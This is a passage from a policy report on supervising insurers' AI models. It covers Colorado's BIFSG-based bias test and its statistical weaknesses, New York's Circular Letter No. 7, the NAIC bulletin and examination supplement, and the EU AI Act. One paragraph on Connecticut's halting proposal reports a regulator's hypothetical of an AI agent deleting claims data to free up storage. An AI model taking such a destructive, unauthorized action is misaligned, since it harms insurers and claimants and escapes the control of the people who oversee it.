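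Every April the insurer would report the results to the division, including the approval gaps, the average premium for each group, the coefficients and any remediation. The maximum penalty for noncompliance is the loss of the insurer's licence.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

BIFSG extends an older method, BISG, which uses only surnames and addresses. Researchers developed BISG to study racial gaps in health care, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). The CFPB later relied on it in car-loan cases, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Republican staff in Congress called the results "junk science".

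The newer method applies Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence comes in:

P(race | surname, first name, area) = P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of this product over all races

*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains that the surname term comes from a Census Bureau list of the racial make-up of people with each surname. The area term is the share of all people of a given race who live in the area.

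Take an applicant in a population with only two groups, with invented figures:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with her surname who belong to the group | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the group with her first name | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Share of the group living in her area | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Product of the three, rescaled | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Estimated probability | 57% | 43% |

Her names alone give a 31% probability that she is Black, and adding her address raises it to 57%. An insurer could label her Black, with a 43% chance of being wrong, or count her as 0.57 of a Black applicant and 0.43 of a White one. The draft doesn't specify which, and Milliman reports that several commenters pointed this out to the division. The choice matters because estimates of group gaps are very sensitive to the cutoff for assigning a label, according to a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues that Xin and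 colleagues cite.

Multiplying the terms is valid only if names and addresses are independent within each race. They are not quite independent, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

### How often the estimates are wrong

*STRATA* (2025), a paper on race inference for fair lending, reports that the older method misclassifies 15.1% of voters in Florida. Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. The method's label matched the reported race for 86.1% of the voters it labelled White and 73.9% of those it labelled Black. But of the 433,825 voters who reported being Black, it labelled only 65% as Black and labelled 32% as White.

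Xin and colleagues then measured how these errors affect estimates of price gaps between groups. They assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters' using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using BIFSG labels. For Hispanic voters, the gap was $3.55 using self-reported race and $3.32 using BIFSG labels.

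Mislabelling affects the measured gap in two opposing ways. It mixes the groups, which alone would have reduced the measured gap for Black voters to $1.71. But BIFSG also tends to assign people to the group that dominates their ZIP code, so a Black voter in a mostly White area is more likely to count as White. Because premiums also depend on ZIP code, the measured gap then includes some of the price difference between neighborhoods, which widens it. This second effect is probably unusually strong in this data set, where price varies only with ZIP code, age and gender. A life insurer's gaps might behave differently.

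They could still be wrong in either direction. *STRATA* cites research by Argyle and Barber (2024) showing that BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as White. If those applicants are also the most likely to be approved, the people still labeled as minorities will look worse off than the group really is. *STRATA* also cites a finding by Greenwald and colleagues (2024) that such errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

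*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard estimates are reliable only if the outcome is independent of race once the analyst knows the person's surname, address and other recorded characteristics. A model that uses purchasing habits could easily violate this condition, because two neighbors with the same surname, one Black and one White, may shop differently and get different quotes. Xin and colleagues conclude that a test with estimated race is a useful diagnostic but not a definitive measure of discrimination.

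### What the cutoffs let through

A cutoff in percentage points is lenient where an insurer approves nearly everyone. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 86% of Black applicants, and the permitted controls make no difference, it passes because the gap is only four points. But it denies 10% of White applicants and 14% of Black applicants, so denials are 40% more common among Black applicants. At approval rates of 98% and 94%, denials would be three times as common and the insurer would still pass. At 50% and 45%, the insurer would have to do further testing, although denials would be only 10% more common.

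Errors in the labels can hide a larger gap. Let the true approval rates be 90% for White applicants and 84% for Black applicants, a gap of six points that should trigger further testing. Suppose that 95% of the "White" labels and 80% of the "Black" labels are right, and that the errors are unrelated to the outcomes. The insurer then measures these rates:

- labelled White: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 84 = 89.7%
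- labelled Black: 0.80 × 84 + 0.20 × 90 = 85.2%

The measured gap is 4.5 points, so the insurer passes. In general, the measured gap between two groups is the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the sum of the two shares of correct labels minus one. Here the factor is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. Among the Black and White voters in the North Carolina data, 89% of the "White" labels and 77% of the "Black" labels were right. At those rates, a true gap of about 7.5 points would measure as five. If the errors are related to the outcomes, as they were in North Carolina, a true gap smaller than that could reach the cutoff, or a larger one could measure below it.

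In its comments on the draft, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, raised a further problem with using p-values for small insurers. Suppose an insurer knows every applicant's race and approves 90% of 400 White applicants and 84% of 100 Black applicants. The draft's regression, without controls, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so testing stops. An insurer with the same approval rates but twice as many applicants in each group would get a p-value of about 0.02 and have to continue testing to find the cause of the gap.

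### A coefficient that always moves

The final step of the draft has the opposite fault, because almost any external variable that reaches it would fail. In a linear regression, the coefficient of a variable such as credit score follows a simple rule:

coefficient without race = coefficient with race + g × d

g is the price gap between the groups that remains after the regression accounts for all the other variables, and d measures how closely race is associated with credit score when the remaining variables are held constant. The two coefficients are equal only if g or d is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data. If poor credit adds 50.0 cents per $1,000 in the first regression and 49.9 cents in the second, that tenth of a cent makes the use of credit scores unfairly discriminatory under the draft. In the logistic regression for approvals, the coefficients usually change even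 when race is uncorrelated with the other variables.

The American Academy of Actuaries warned the division that adding variables to a regression often changes the coefficients already in it, because the regression estimates them all jointly. The draft also fails a variable whether its coefficient grows or shrinks when race is added, although growth suggests that the variable was not acting as a proxy for race.

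A minimum size and a significance test would stop the comparison from flagging tiny changes, but it can also miss the proxy effect it is meant to find. The insurer in the two-area example charges 440 in U and 660 in V. Members of B pay 616 on average, 12% above the overall average of 550, so the premium test would send this insurer on to the variable test. It would pass that test because its prices depend only on area, so the coefficient for living in V is 220 whether or not the regression includes group. If the insurer ran the same two regressions on its customers' losses, the coefficient would fall from 220 to 100 when group was added. The difference of 120 is the proxy effect that Lindholm and colleagues' averaging formula removes.

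Real pricing formulas are rarely so simple. A straight-line regression fits them imperfectly, so the coefficients do move, but partly because of the poor fit. Testing losses would avoid this problem, but it's harder in life insurance than in car insurance because many policyholders die decades after they buy a policy.

The draft also departs from the statute by omitting losses. Under the act, a negative outcome is unfair only if it exceeds the reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, including losses and costs. No step of the draft makes that comparison. An insurer could fail even if its credit variable predicted deaths perfectly, and the draft gives it no opportunity to present that evidence. The division could point out that the statutory definition begins with "include", so other conduct may also count as unfair. Even so, a rule that ignored losses would invite a legal challenge.

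The draft also lacks two less important provisions that the act requires: one setting a reasonable period for fixing a model, and one letting insurers use data sources that the division has already cleared.

### The insurers' objections and the advocates' case

Life insurers objected to Colorado's approach before the draft test appeared. Brian Bayerle, senior actuary at the trade association American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), called it "extremely prescriptive" in response to a February 2023 draft on governance. He told Morelli, in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, that the required information would not lend itself to useful analysis. The reinsurer Gen Re had argued more specifically, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance*, that BIFSG will misclassify some people, including those who identify with several races, and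 that an insurer cannot interpret the results without a benchmark population and a threshold. The 2023 draft test answered part of that objection by supplying thresholds.

In June 2024 the ACLI presented its own version of the test (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). In comments that July, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the freedom this version gave insurers to choose among methods of inferring race. The Academy also suggested that a variable should count against an insurer only if it contributed "materially" to the result, which would deal with the problem of trivial changes.

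An insurer that can choose its method could try several and report the one that passes. The Academy had told the division that using the 2010 or the 2020 Census, or single labels instead of probabilities, could lead to different conclusions about whether an insurer discriminates. A better compromise would be for the division to set one method for every insurer and update it as methods improve, or to require results under several specified methods.

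The actuaries' objections to the regressions themselves are stronger. The permitted controls leave out health history, which is central to life underwriting. If one group has more serious illness, the approval test may show a gap that external data did not cause. The later variable test includes health history, which limits the damage, but insurers would still have to do the extra work. Policy type is also too broad a control. It combines ordinary whole-life policies with final-expense policies, whose buyers go through different underwriting and have different death rates. If one group buys more final-expense cover, its average premium could be higher for that reason alone.

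By September 2024 the Academy agreed with participants at a meeting on the ACLI draft that premiums are "generally not a good outcome to test", because many factors outside the models affect them (American Academy of Actuaries, September 2024). It also doubted whether some companies sell enough policies in Colorado to produce credible results. The draft combines several years of data, which would help companies with few policies but would not remove the effect of outside factors on premiums.

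Consumer advocates have argued mainly from the law's purpose. In May 2021, while the legislature was considering the bill, Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice said it "asks insurers to do their part and test their practices for racial bias", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Urge Colorado Legislators to Take Action*. Birnbaum pointed out that after George Floyd's murder, many insurance executives had promised to fight systemic racism. Advocates also listed credit history, ZIP code, education and occupation among the car-insurance factors that needed review. Later, the Center and the Consumer Federation of America urged the division to apply its life-insurance governance rules to car insurance almost unchanged, but industry groups said the two products were too different.

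The advocates' arguments are good reasons to require some kind of test. Even an imperfect measure can reveal a 15-point gap that nobody had looked for. But these arguments don't justify the "any difference" rule, which would flag harmless variables along with harmful ones.

### New York's letter

New York took a less numerical approach. On July 11, 2024, its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers external data and AI in underwriting and pricing (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*). Unlike Colorado's draft, the letter is not limited to life insurance.

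Mayer Brown (2024) and *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024) describe the three-step assessment at the core of the letter. An insurer first checks whether its data or model has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. The insurer does all this before using the model, and documents the search. It tests again at regular intervals or when it changes its use of the data or AI, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra.

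New York encourages insurers to use several statistical metrics along with a qualitative assessment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NY regulators focus on potential for AI discrimination by insurers*. It does not prescribe a single regression or a passing score. The commentary on JD Supra gives an example of a metric, the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable outcomes by another's. Plainstamp's anonymous compliance guide, *NYDFS Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) builder's guide*, adds odds ratios and marginal effects.

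These metrics can make the same insurer look very different. With approval rates of 90% and 86%, the adverse impact ratio is 86 ÷ 90 = 0.96, which looks close to equal. The odds of denial are 10 to 90 for one group and 14 to 86 for the other, an odds ratio of 1.47. The marginal effect is four percentage points, which would pass in Colorado. An insurer that calculates all three is unlikely to miss one group's higher denial rate, but it must judge for itself whether the effect is disproportionate.

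The biggest difference between the two states is that New York's test includes a search for a better model, while Colorado's draft test is meant to identify the variable at fault. Consumer Reports supported the search but wanted it to go further. Its *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024), on the proposed version, called for a proactive duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms and use them. The JD Supra commentary complains that the third step lets the department challenge even lawful, actuarially sound pricing.

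Whether a formula is "less discriminatory" still depends on the measure. Averaging out group membership narrowed the premium gap in one of the earlier examples and widened it in another. An insurer looking for the smallest gap would adopt the formula in the first case and reject it in the second, even though it removes a proxy effect in both. Xin and colleagues note that New York's insurers may also infer race by accepted statistical methods. BIFSG's errors can therefore affect their assessments too.

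The letter has less legal force than a regulation. Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as guidance that signals the department's enforcement priorities. To penalize an insurer, the department would need to rely on the insurance statutes behind the letter. But insurers have good reason to follow the guidance, because the department may audit their use of external data and AI during an examination. The department supervises about 1,960 companies, according to Newsday.

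### Colorado's reporting waiver

Regulation 10-1-1, the Colorado Division of Insurance's governance rule, requires insurers to describe their testing for unfair discrimination in annual reports, but the state has not yet defined the tests. In October 2024 the division waived this requirement for life insurers through Bulletin B-10.004 because it had not adopted a testing regulation. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the division extended the waiver to the reports due in December 2025 and told insurers that later reports would have to describe their tests.

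On June 10, 2026, the division reissued the bulletin without an end date. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and continues for each type of insurance until the division adopts testing rules for that type. The division had still not adopted the life-insurance test nearly three years after publishing the draft.

In the meantime, insurers must still follow the rest of the governance regulation and the statute's general ban on unfair racial discrimination, which does not depend on any testing rule. But the statute's separate ban on unfair uses of external data operates "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner". The act also required the division to report to legislators each year on any changes in insurance rates that resulted from its prohibitions, but that requirement expired on July 1, 2025, before the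 division had adopted a test.

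## How insurance supervisors examine insurers' models

An insurance department can supervise models without a numerical bias test, as Colorado's has had to do. The department reviews what an insurer files before changing its prices, and it can examine the company afterwards. Some states also require insurers to keep records on their models in the meantime.

### From the rate filing to the examination

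Suppose a car insurer introduces one model to help set premiums and another to pick out suspicious claims for its fraud investigators. The pricing model changes the insurer's rates, so the insurer has to file them. In a state with prior approval, a reviewer can stop a faulty model before customers pay prices based on it. In other states, customers may already be paying those prices by the time of the review.

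The reviewer compares the proposed price differences with differences in expected loss, and can ask which variables the model uses and which past claims support them. One review can cover several models. The NAIC's draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (2026), a questionnaire for examiners, classifies credit scoring, drawing territory boundaries, data from devices that track driving, and price optimization as ratemaking.

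Rate approval does not cover the fraud model, because that model does not set prices. Suppose drivers in two ZIP codes pay the same premium, but the model sends 3% of claims from one and 9% from the other to investigators. Honest claimants in the second ZIP code will more often wait longer for their money, and the rate tables will not show it. If the insurer also wrongly refuses some of their claims, the recorded losses for that ZIP code will fall, and a reviewer who relies on those losses will underestimate the cost of insuring its residents.

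Price review misses marketing models for a similar reason. A department can approve one price for everybody while the insurer advertises the policy only to people its model selects. To find this kind of harm, the department has to examine the insurer's conduct, and its examiners have to know that the model exists.

An examination that finds a violation can end in anything from an informal agreement to a fine. The NAIC's draft calls for insurers to list past regulatory actions over a model, such as voluntary compliance plans, restitution and consent orders. The department can also suspend or revoke a licence. The threat is powerful, but carrying it out against a large insurer would force many customers to look for cover elsewhere, so milder sanctions are probably more usable.

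### Colorado's standing duties

Colorado supervises models between filings and examinations through the Division of Insurance's Regulation 10-1-1, *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*. The regulation took effect for life insurers on November 14, 2023, and an amendment effective October 15, 2025 extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans. It applies when an insurer uses external consumer data, or a model containing such data, in any insurance practice, which under the Colorado statute includes marketing and claims management. The fraud model would be covered if it used credit scores, but not if it used only the insurer's own claim records.

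The definition of external data differs slightly between the three types of insurance. For car insurers, it includes telematics, the driving data that a phone or a device in the car collects. For life insurers, it includes a person's occupation, unless the occupation is directly related to the risk of illness or death. For health insurers, it excludes medical records.

An insurer covered by the regulation must put its board, or a committee of the board, in charge of overseeing these data and models. It must have a working group with members from departments such as legal, underwriting, data science and customer service. It must keep an inventory of every data source and model, with version numbers, and explain any material change. It must also monitor whether a model's performance drifts. An insurer that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible for meeting these requirements, although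 the vendor can send documents directly to the division.

The regulation also requires an insurer's complaints process to give customers enough information to take "meaningful action" when external data lead to an adverse decision. For example, a driver who learns that an old court record raised her premium can check whether the record is hers.

Life insurers had to file a progress report by June 1, 2024 and their first compliance report by December 1 of that year. Car and health insurers' deadlines for the same two reports were December 1, 2025 and July 1, 2026. The compliance report is due every year, and an officer of the company signs it. An insurer that cannot attest to compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem. An insurer that uses no external data signs a yearly statement saying so. It must file a report before it starts using any, but the regulation does not make it wait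 for the division's approval.

The annual report must cover thirteen components of the insurer's framework in no more than ten pages, including an executive summary. With less than a page for each component, the report can show that a process exists but can hardly show how well it works. To judge a particular model, the division would need the underlying documents, which it can request. Outsiders have little chance to judge a model themselves because the statute's confidentiality rules cover what insurers submit.

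The regulation requires an insurer to remedy unfair racial discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". This duty has no effect until Colorado adopts its test, so for now an insurer can comply with the governance rules without measuring how its prices differ by race. To enforce the statute's general ban, the division would have to build a case without test results.

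### A clinician's responsibility for refusals of care

The 2025 amendment requires that when a health insurer uses external data, or a model that relies on such data, in deciding to refuse or modify a request for care, a health-care provider acting for the insurer must be "ultimately responsible" for the decision. The rule covers requests made before or during care. For example, if an insurer uses such a model in refusing a patient another week in a rehabilitation clinic, a doctor could be responsible for the refusal.

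The rule has large gaps. It does not cover a model that recommends refusals from medical records alone, because those records do not count as external data. It also does not apply when the insurer refuses to pay for care the patient has already received. It does not set a minimum time for the doctor to spend on the file or require the doctor to form an opinion before seeing the model's recommendation.

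Human involvement may not make insurers' decisions more accurate. In August 2026, according to committee minutes from the NAIC (2026), Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, described a scenario in which a health insurer's almost fully automated claims process produced better outcomes than its usual one. Most people he had discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft added that when a car insurer used AI for its first contact with claimants, 35% of customers immediately asked for a representative.

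These are anecdotes, but they suggest two purposes for a human-review duty: to catch the model's mistakes and to give the patient somebody accountable. Colorado's wording serves the second purpose better. The division could check whether it also serves the first by asking how often the responsible doctors overrule the model, and how often they are right when they do.

### The NAIC's model bulletin

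Many other states rely on a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that the NAIC wrote for all states. The NAIC adopted it unanimously on December 4, 2023, according to JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area*. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, told regulators in a panel discussion recorded by the NAIC (2026) that 25 states had adopted the bulletin by June 2026.

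Under the bulletin, insurers should run a program to control their AI systems, with validation before use and retesting afterwards. The bulletin covers more than Colorado's regulation because it applies even to AI systems that don't use external consumer data. But it relies on existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims settlement for enforcement. A weak program gives the department a reason to look more closely at an insurer, but the department must still find a violation of one of those laws.

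Connecticut issued its version of the NAIC bulletin, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), on February 26, 2024. According to the department's announcement (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024), the bulletin lists the documents insurers may have to produce in an examination. The law firm Day Pitney (2024) noted that Connecticut added an annual certification, which the NAIC's text does not require. The form, the department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, is only for domestic insurers, meaning those organized under Connecticut law, so an insurer from another state can sell policies in Connecticut without signing it.

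### What the supplement collects

The bulletin describes what an insurer should have in place, and the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is meant to help examiners find out whether it does. The supplement consists of four optional questionnaires, called exhibits. A department can attach them to an examination of an insurer's finances or of its treatment of customers, and can cut them down to the questions it needs. Version 5.0, which the NAIC presented at the end of August 2026, collects the following:

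| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, the number and type of models that affect customers or finances, and an inventory of models with the insurer's own risk ratings |
| B | An account of its AI program, as a narrative or a checklist, including the board's role, testing, and control of vendors |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, such as its version, developer, limitations, last test date and any regulatory action over it |
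| D | Which of 24 named types of data its models use, from aerial images to weather, and whether each comes from inside the company or from a vendor |

Exhibit A has separate rows for marketing, claims and fraud, so it covers the decisions that rate approval doesn't. The car insurer in the example would count its fraud model there. If it rated the model high-risk, it would describe how it had tested the model in Exhibit C and report in Exhibit D whether the model used addresses, criminal convictions or voice analysis. An examiner worried about the two ZIP codes would then know which claim files to pull.

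The supplement gathers evidence but does not define how much bias is acceptable. In Exhibit C, insurers describe how they test for unfair discrimination. One insurer could complete the form by saying that it checks its inputs for protected traits, and another by saying that it estimates customers' race and compares their outcomes. The NAIC defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as one that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards, so the examiner must already know what those standards forbid. The draft also states that its questions about an insurer's program create no new requirements for that program. That wording came from Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator, according to February minutes from the NAIC (2026).

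A more serious weakness is that the insurer decides which models are high-risk. The fraud model would drop out of Exhibit C if the insurer rated it moderate-risk. Version 5.0 partly addresses this by having examiners ask for an inventory of models and an explanation of how the insurer rates them, including the risk before any controls. An examiner who disagrees with a rating can ask about that model, provided the insurer listed it.

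The draft's definition of materiality, taken from financial examinations, could make the problem worse. It means the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the company's financial position. If a model overcharges 2,000 members of a minority group by $100 a year, the total is $200,000. That is a serious harm to those customers, but it would hardly show in the accounts of an insurer that collects a billion dollars in premiums. Exhibit A helps by counting models with a direct effect on consumers separately from those with a material financial effect. But insurers are still instructed to consider materiality when they rate a model's risk in Exhibit C.

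The NAIC also had to decide whether to include generalized linear models (GLMs), relatively simple formulas that combine a factor for each characteristic to produce a price. The life insurers' association asked the NAIC to exclude GLMs because their workings are transparent. Version 5.0 keeps them but counts them in a separate column, so a department can leave them out of later questions.

Keeping them was the right decision if examiners should look for proxy discrimination. The insurer in the earlier two-area example charged 440 in U and 660 in V. A GLM could produce those prices from a base of 440 and a factor of 1.5 for living in V. That formula is easy to read, but it doesn't show that more than half of the price difference comes from the areas' different mix of groups.

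### The twelve-state pilot

Twelve states began piloting the supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They generally approached insurers based in their own state, according to the law firm Bressler (2026). The pilot was small; Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, had said that ten insurers were set to take part, according to Hilton's article *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, which also covers trade groups' objections. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the NAIC's AI working group, said in February that the pilot's questions were deliberately broad so that they could be narrowed with experience.

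Some states added the supplement to an examination they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. By June 1, at least one state had reached Exhibit C, while others had not sent anything because they were waiting for their examinations to begin. When an insurer belonged to a larger group, the states coordinated to avoid asking for the same information twice.

This flexibility suited a trial of the questions, but it makes the answers hard to compare. An insurer answering during a formal examination may take more care than one filling in a survey. If one state asks only for Exhibit A while another asks for all four exhibits, the second state will probably find more problems, even if its insurers are just as good.

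In the pilot, regulators learned mostly about the questions themselves. Insurers were unsure what counted as material, and the draft had used "AI system" and "AI model" loosely. Version 5.0 defines both, along with "direct consumer impact". Insurers are asked to cite the document and page where each policy appears, which makes claims about governance easier to check. The new version also adds questions about how insurers explain their models' decisions and oversee models from vendors.

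The public updates in June and August did not report that any state had found a discriminatory model, corrected a price or penalized an insurer. That is weak evidence about the insurers, because the pilot was still running and their answers are confidential. But there is not yet public evidence that the supplement can change an outcome for a customer.

At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, gave some useful advice on how to interpret insurers' answers. He said that the most consistent reply he gets about governance is that a human is in the loop. Companies mostly tell him this in conversation, and he has not seen much documentation for it. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. For monitoring, he would ask what the company did when it found a problem, because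 a dashboard that never leads to action is weak evidence. The supplement's questions allow insurers to give such examples, but an examiner who accepts a well-written policy instead will not get them.

The working group planned to publish version 6.0 in October and to consider a final version for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting, scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas (NAIC, *2026 Fall National Meeting*, 2026). At the end of October the supplement was still a draft. The working group's page listed another public discussion of it for November 2 and the group's Dallas session for November 16 (NAIC, *2026 Charges*, 2026). Adoption would not require any state to use the exhibits, because they are optional.

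### Connecticut's proposal to test and to halt

Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed going beyond certification. Insurers there would have to keep testing their AI and have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026). The testing would cover claims as well as underwriting, so it would include decisions that a rate filing leaves out.

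The department would learn more from ongoing testing than from a yearly signature, because a model's results can change after an officer signs for it if a vendor updates it or the insurer's customers change. Whether the proposal would help catch discrimination depends on what insurers have to test, since a claims model can remain stable and accurate on average while it delays one group's claims more than another's.

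The halting requirement addresses a different danger, that of agentic AI. These systems carry out a series of steps without waiting for a person at each one. At the NAIC's August meeting, the Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov gave the example of an agent that deletes an insurer's claims data to free up storage. Mary Block of Vermont compared planning for such a failure with planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. Halting the agent would prevent further deletions, but the insurer would need backups to recover the lost data. In June, Stolyarov had asked whether insurers let agents work in a test environment where only a human can put the results into effect. Michael David Ruiz of Deloitte replied that he had not yet seen a seamless version of this in practice.

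AI agents are still rare in consequential insurance decisions. Imsirovic said that most of those he sees answer common questions or help with research. Before agents start paying claims, it is sensible to require a way of stopping them, but this would do little about bias, because a pricing model that overcharges a minority group is usually working as the insurer authorized.

### Who reads the answers

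All of these tools require staff who can understand a model and have time to examine it. In the pilot, state regulators held weekly calls and attended several training sessions on data science, compliance and governance. The NAIC's page for the working group lists three staff contacts: a director of innovation, an AI policy adviser, and a data scientist who is also an actuary. They can support the states but could not examine the whole industry's models for them.

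If a specialist needed two working days to read each company's answers, reading the answers of New York's roughly 1,960 companies once would take 3,920 working days, or about a year for 18 specialists. Testing models and reviewing claim files would take more time. Not every company uses AI heavily, so a department can save much of the reading time by sending Exhibit A first and following up only where the answers justify it. Colorado's ten-page limit also saves time but allows less detail.

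States can share some of the work. The supplement lets an insurer point to answers it has already given another department, and regulators may accept them if they are still current. This would help a state with few specialists, especially when the insurer uses the same model everywhere. But if the first department missed a problem, the others could miss it too. A model that treats groups similarly in Vermont also may not do so in California, because the customers may differ, so a state that accepts another's description of a model still needs results for its own residents.

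The NAIC is also drafting a framework for registering outside vendors of models and data in property and casualty insurance. For now, an examiner usually depends on the insurer for information about a vendor's product, and the insurer may not have negotiated the right to test the product or to be told about updates.

AI-written complaints are also adding to the departments' workload. Miguel Romero, the NAIC's director of innovation, said in August that regulators had heard that more consumers were using AI to write complaints, which can make it harder to identify the underlying problem and check the facts. State regulators had met in May to compare how their own departments were using AI. AI tools could sort complaints and perhaps find patterns in them, such as a cluster of delayed claims from one ZIP code, but department staff would still have to ask the insurer which model had flagged those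 claims.

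## What cross-sector AI laws require

An insurance department's tools do not apply to banks or employers. A cross-sector law can apply to both, but it has to specify which uses of AI it covers, what firms must do, what affected people can demand, and who enforces it. The European Union and Colorado have answered these questions very differently. As of early December 2026, the main duties had not yet taken effect in either place. Colorado's were due to start in January 2027 and the EU's in December 2027.

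### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a system can qualify as high-risk if it is important for the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes filtering job applications.

Point 5(b) of the list covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those that detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers systems intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance, according to *The AI Act and Its Application in the Insurance Sector* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority.

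Motor insurance is not on the Act's high-risk list. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, says most guides to the Act get this wrong, and adds that property insurance is also excluded. The car insurer in the earlier two-area example could therefore charge 440 and 660 in Europe without being subject to the high-risk duties.

The Act's Recital 58 gives financial exclusion and discrimination as reasons for listing essential services. Those reasons seem to apply to motor insurance too, because drivers in the EU must have cover, and someone who can't afford it may be unable to get to work. Life and health insurers handle more intimate data, which might justify treating them more strictly but is a weaker reason for leaving motor insurers out altogether.

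Point 5(c) is also limited to assessing risk and setting prices, so it does not seem to cover a model that helps a health insurer refuse a claim.

A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer makes that judgment itself and must document it. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating something about them, such as their health or finances, so it does not cover a model that scores loan applicants.

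### Duties on data, oversight and impact

Suppose a life insurer in Lyon buys a pricing model from a software firm. The EU AI Act places most of the duties on the developer, or "provider". The software firm must train and test the model on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must manage the model's risks for as long as the model is in use, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must also design the model so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. An insurer that builds its own model takes on these duties.

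The insurer, as deployer, must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor the results and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. An applicant who believes a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

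Lenders and life and health insurers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most other private firms don't have to, unless they provide public services. The assessment describes how the firm will use the system, which groups it may affect, what specific harms they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The firm sends the results to the authority that supervises it under the Act.

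None of these duties includes a passing score. Unlike Colorado's draft test for life insurers, the AI Act lets the developer choose how to look for bias and how much to tolerate. The software firm can therefore pick among tests that may give different results for the same prices. Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice.

The developer of a credit or insurance system first assesses its own compliance and declares that the model conforms, without an outside inspector. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and for banks and insurers the authority is normally the existing financial supervisor. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever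 the provider is established.

### The postponement

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation that came into force six days before that date, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow preparation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its developer significantly changes its design, so a bank could keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting them.

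The same amendment made it easier to test for bias using sensitive personal data. EU law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of personal data, which a firm needs a specific legal basis to process. The original Act gave developers of high-risk systems a legal basis to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extended it to deployers, and to AI systems outside the high-risk class, where the processing is strictly necessary.

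This could help a motor insurer that needs group data for the averaging formula of Lindholm and colleagues. The insurer would still have to obtain the data, and setting a price with the formula might not count as correcting a bias. Motor insurers can also choose not to use the permission, since the amendment imposes no new duty to test.

### Credit scores under European privacy law

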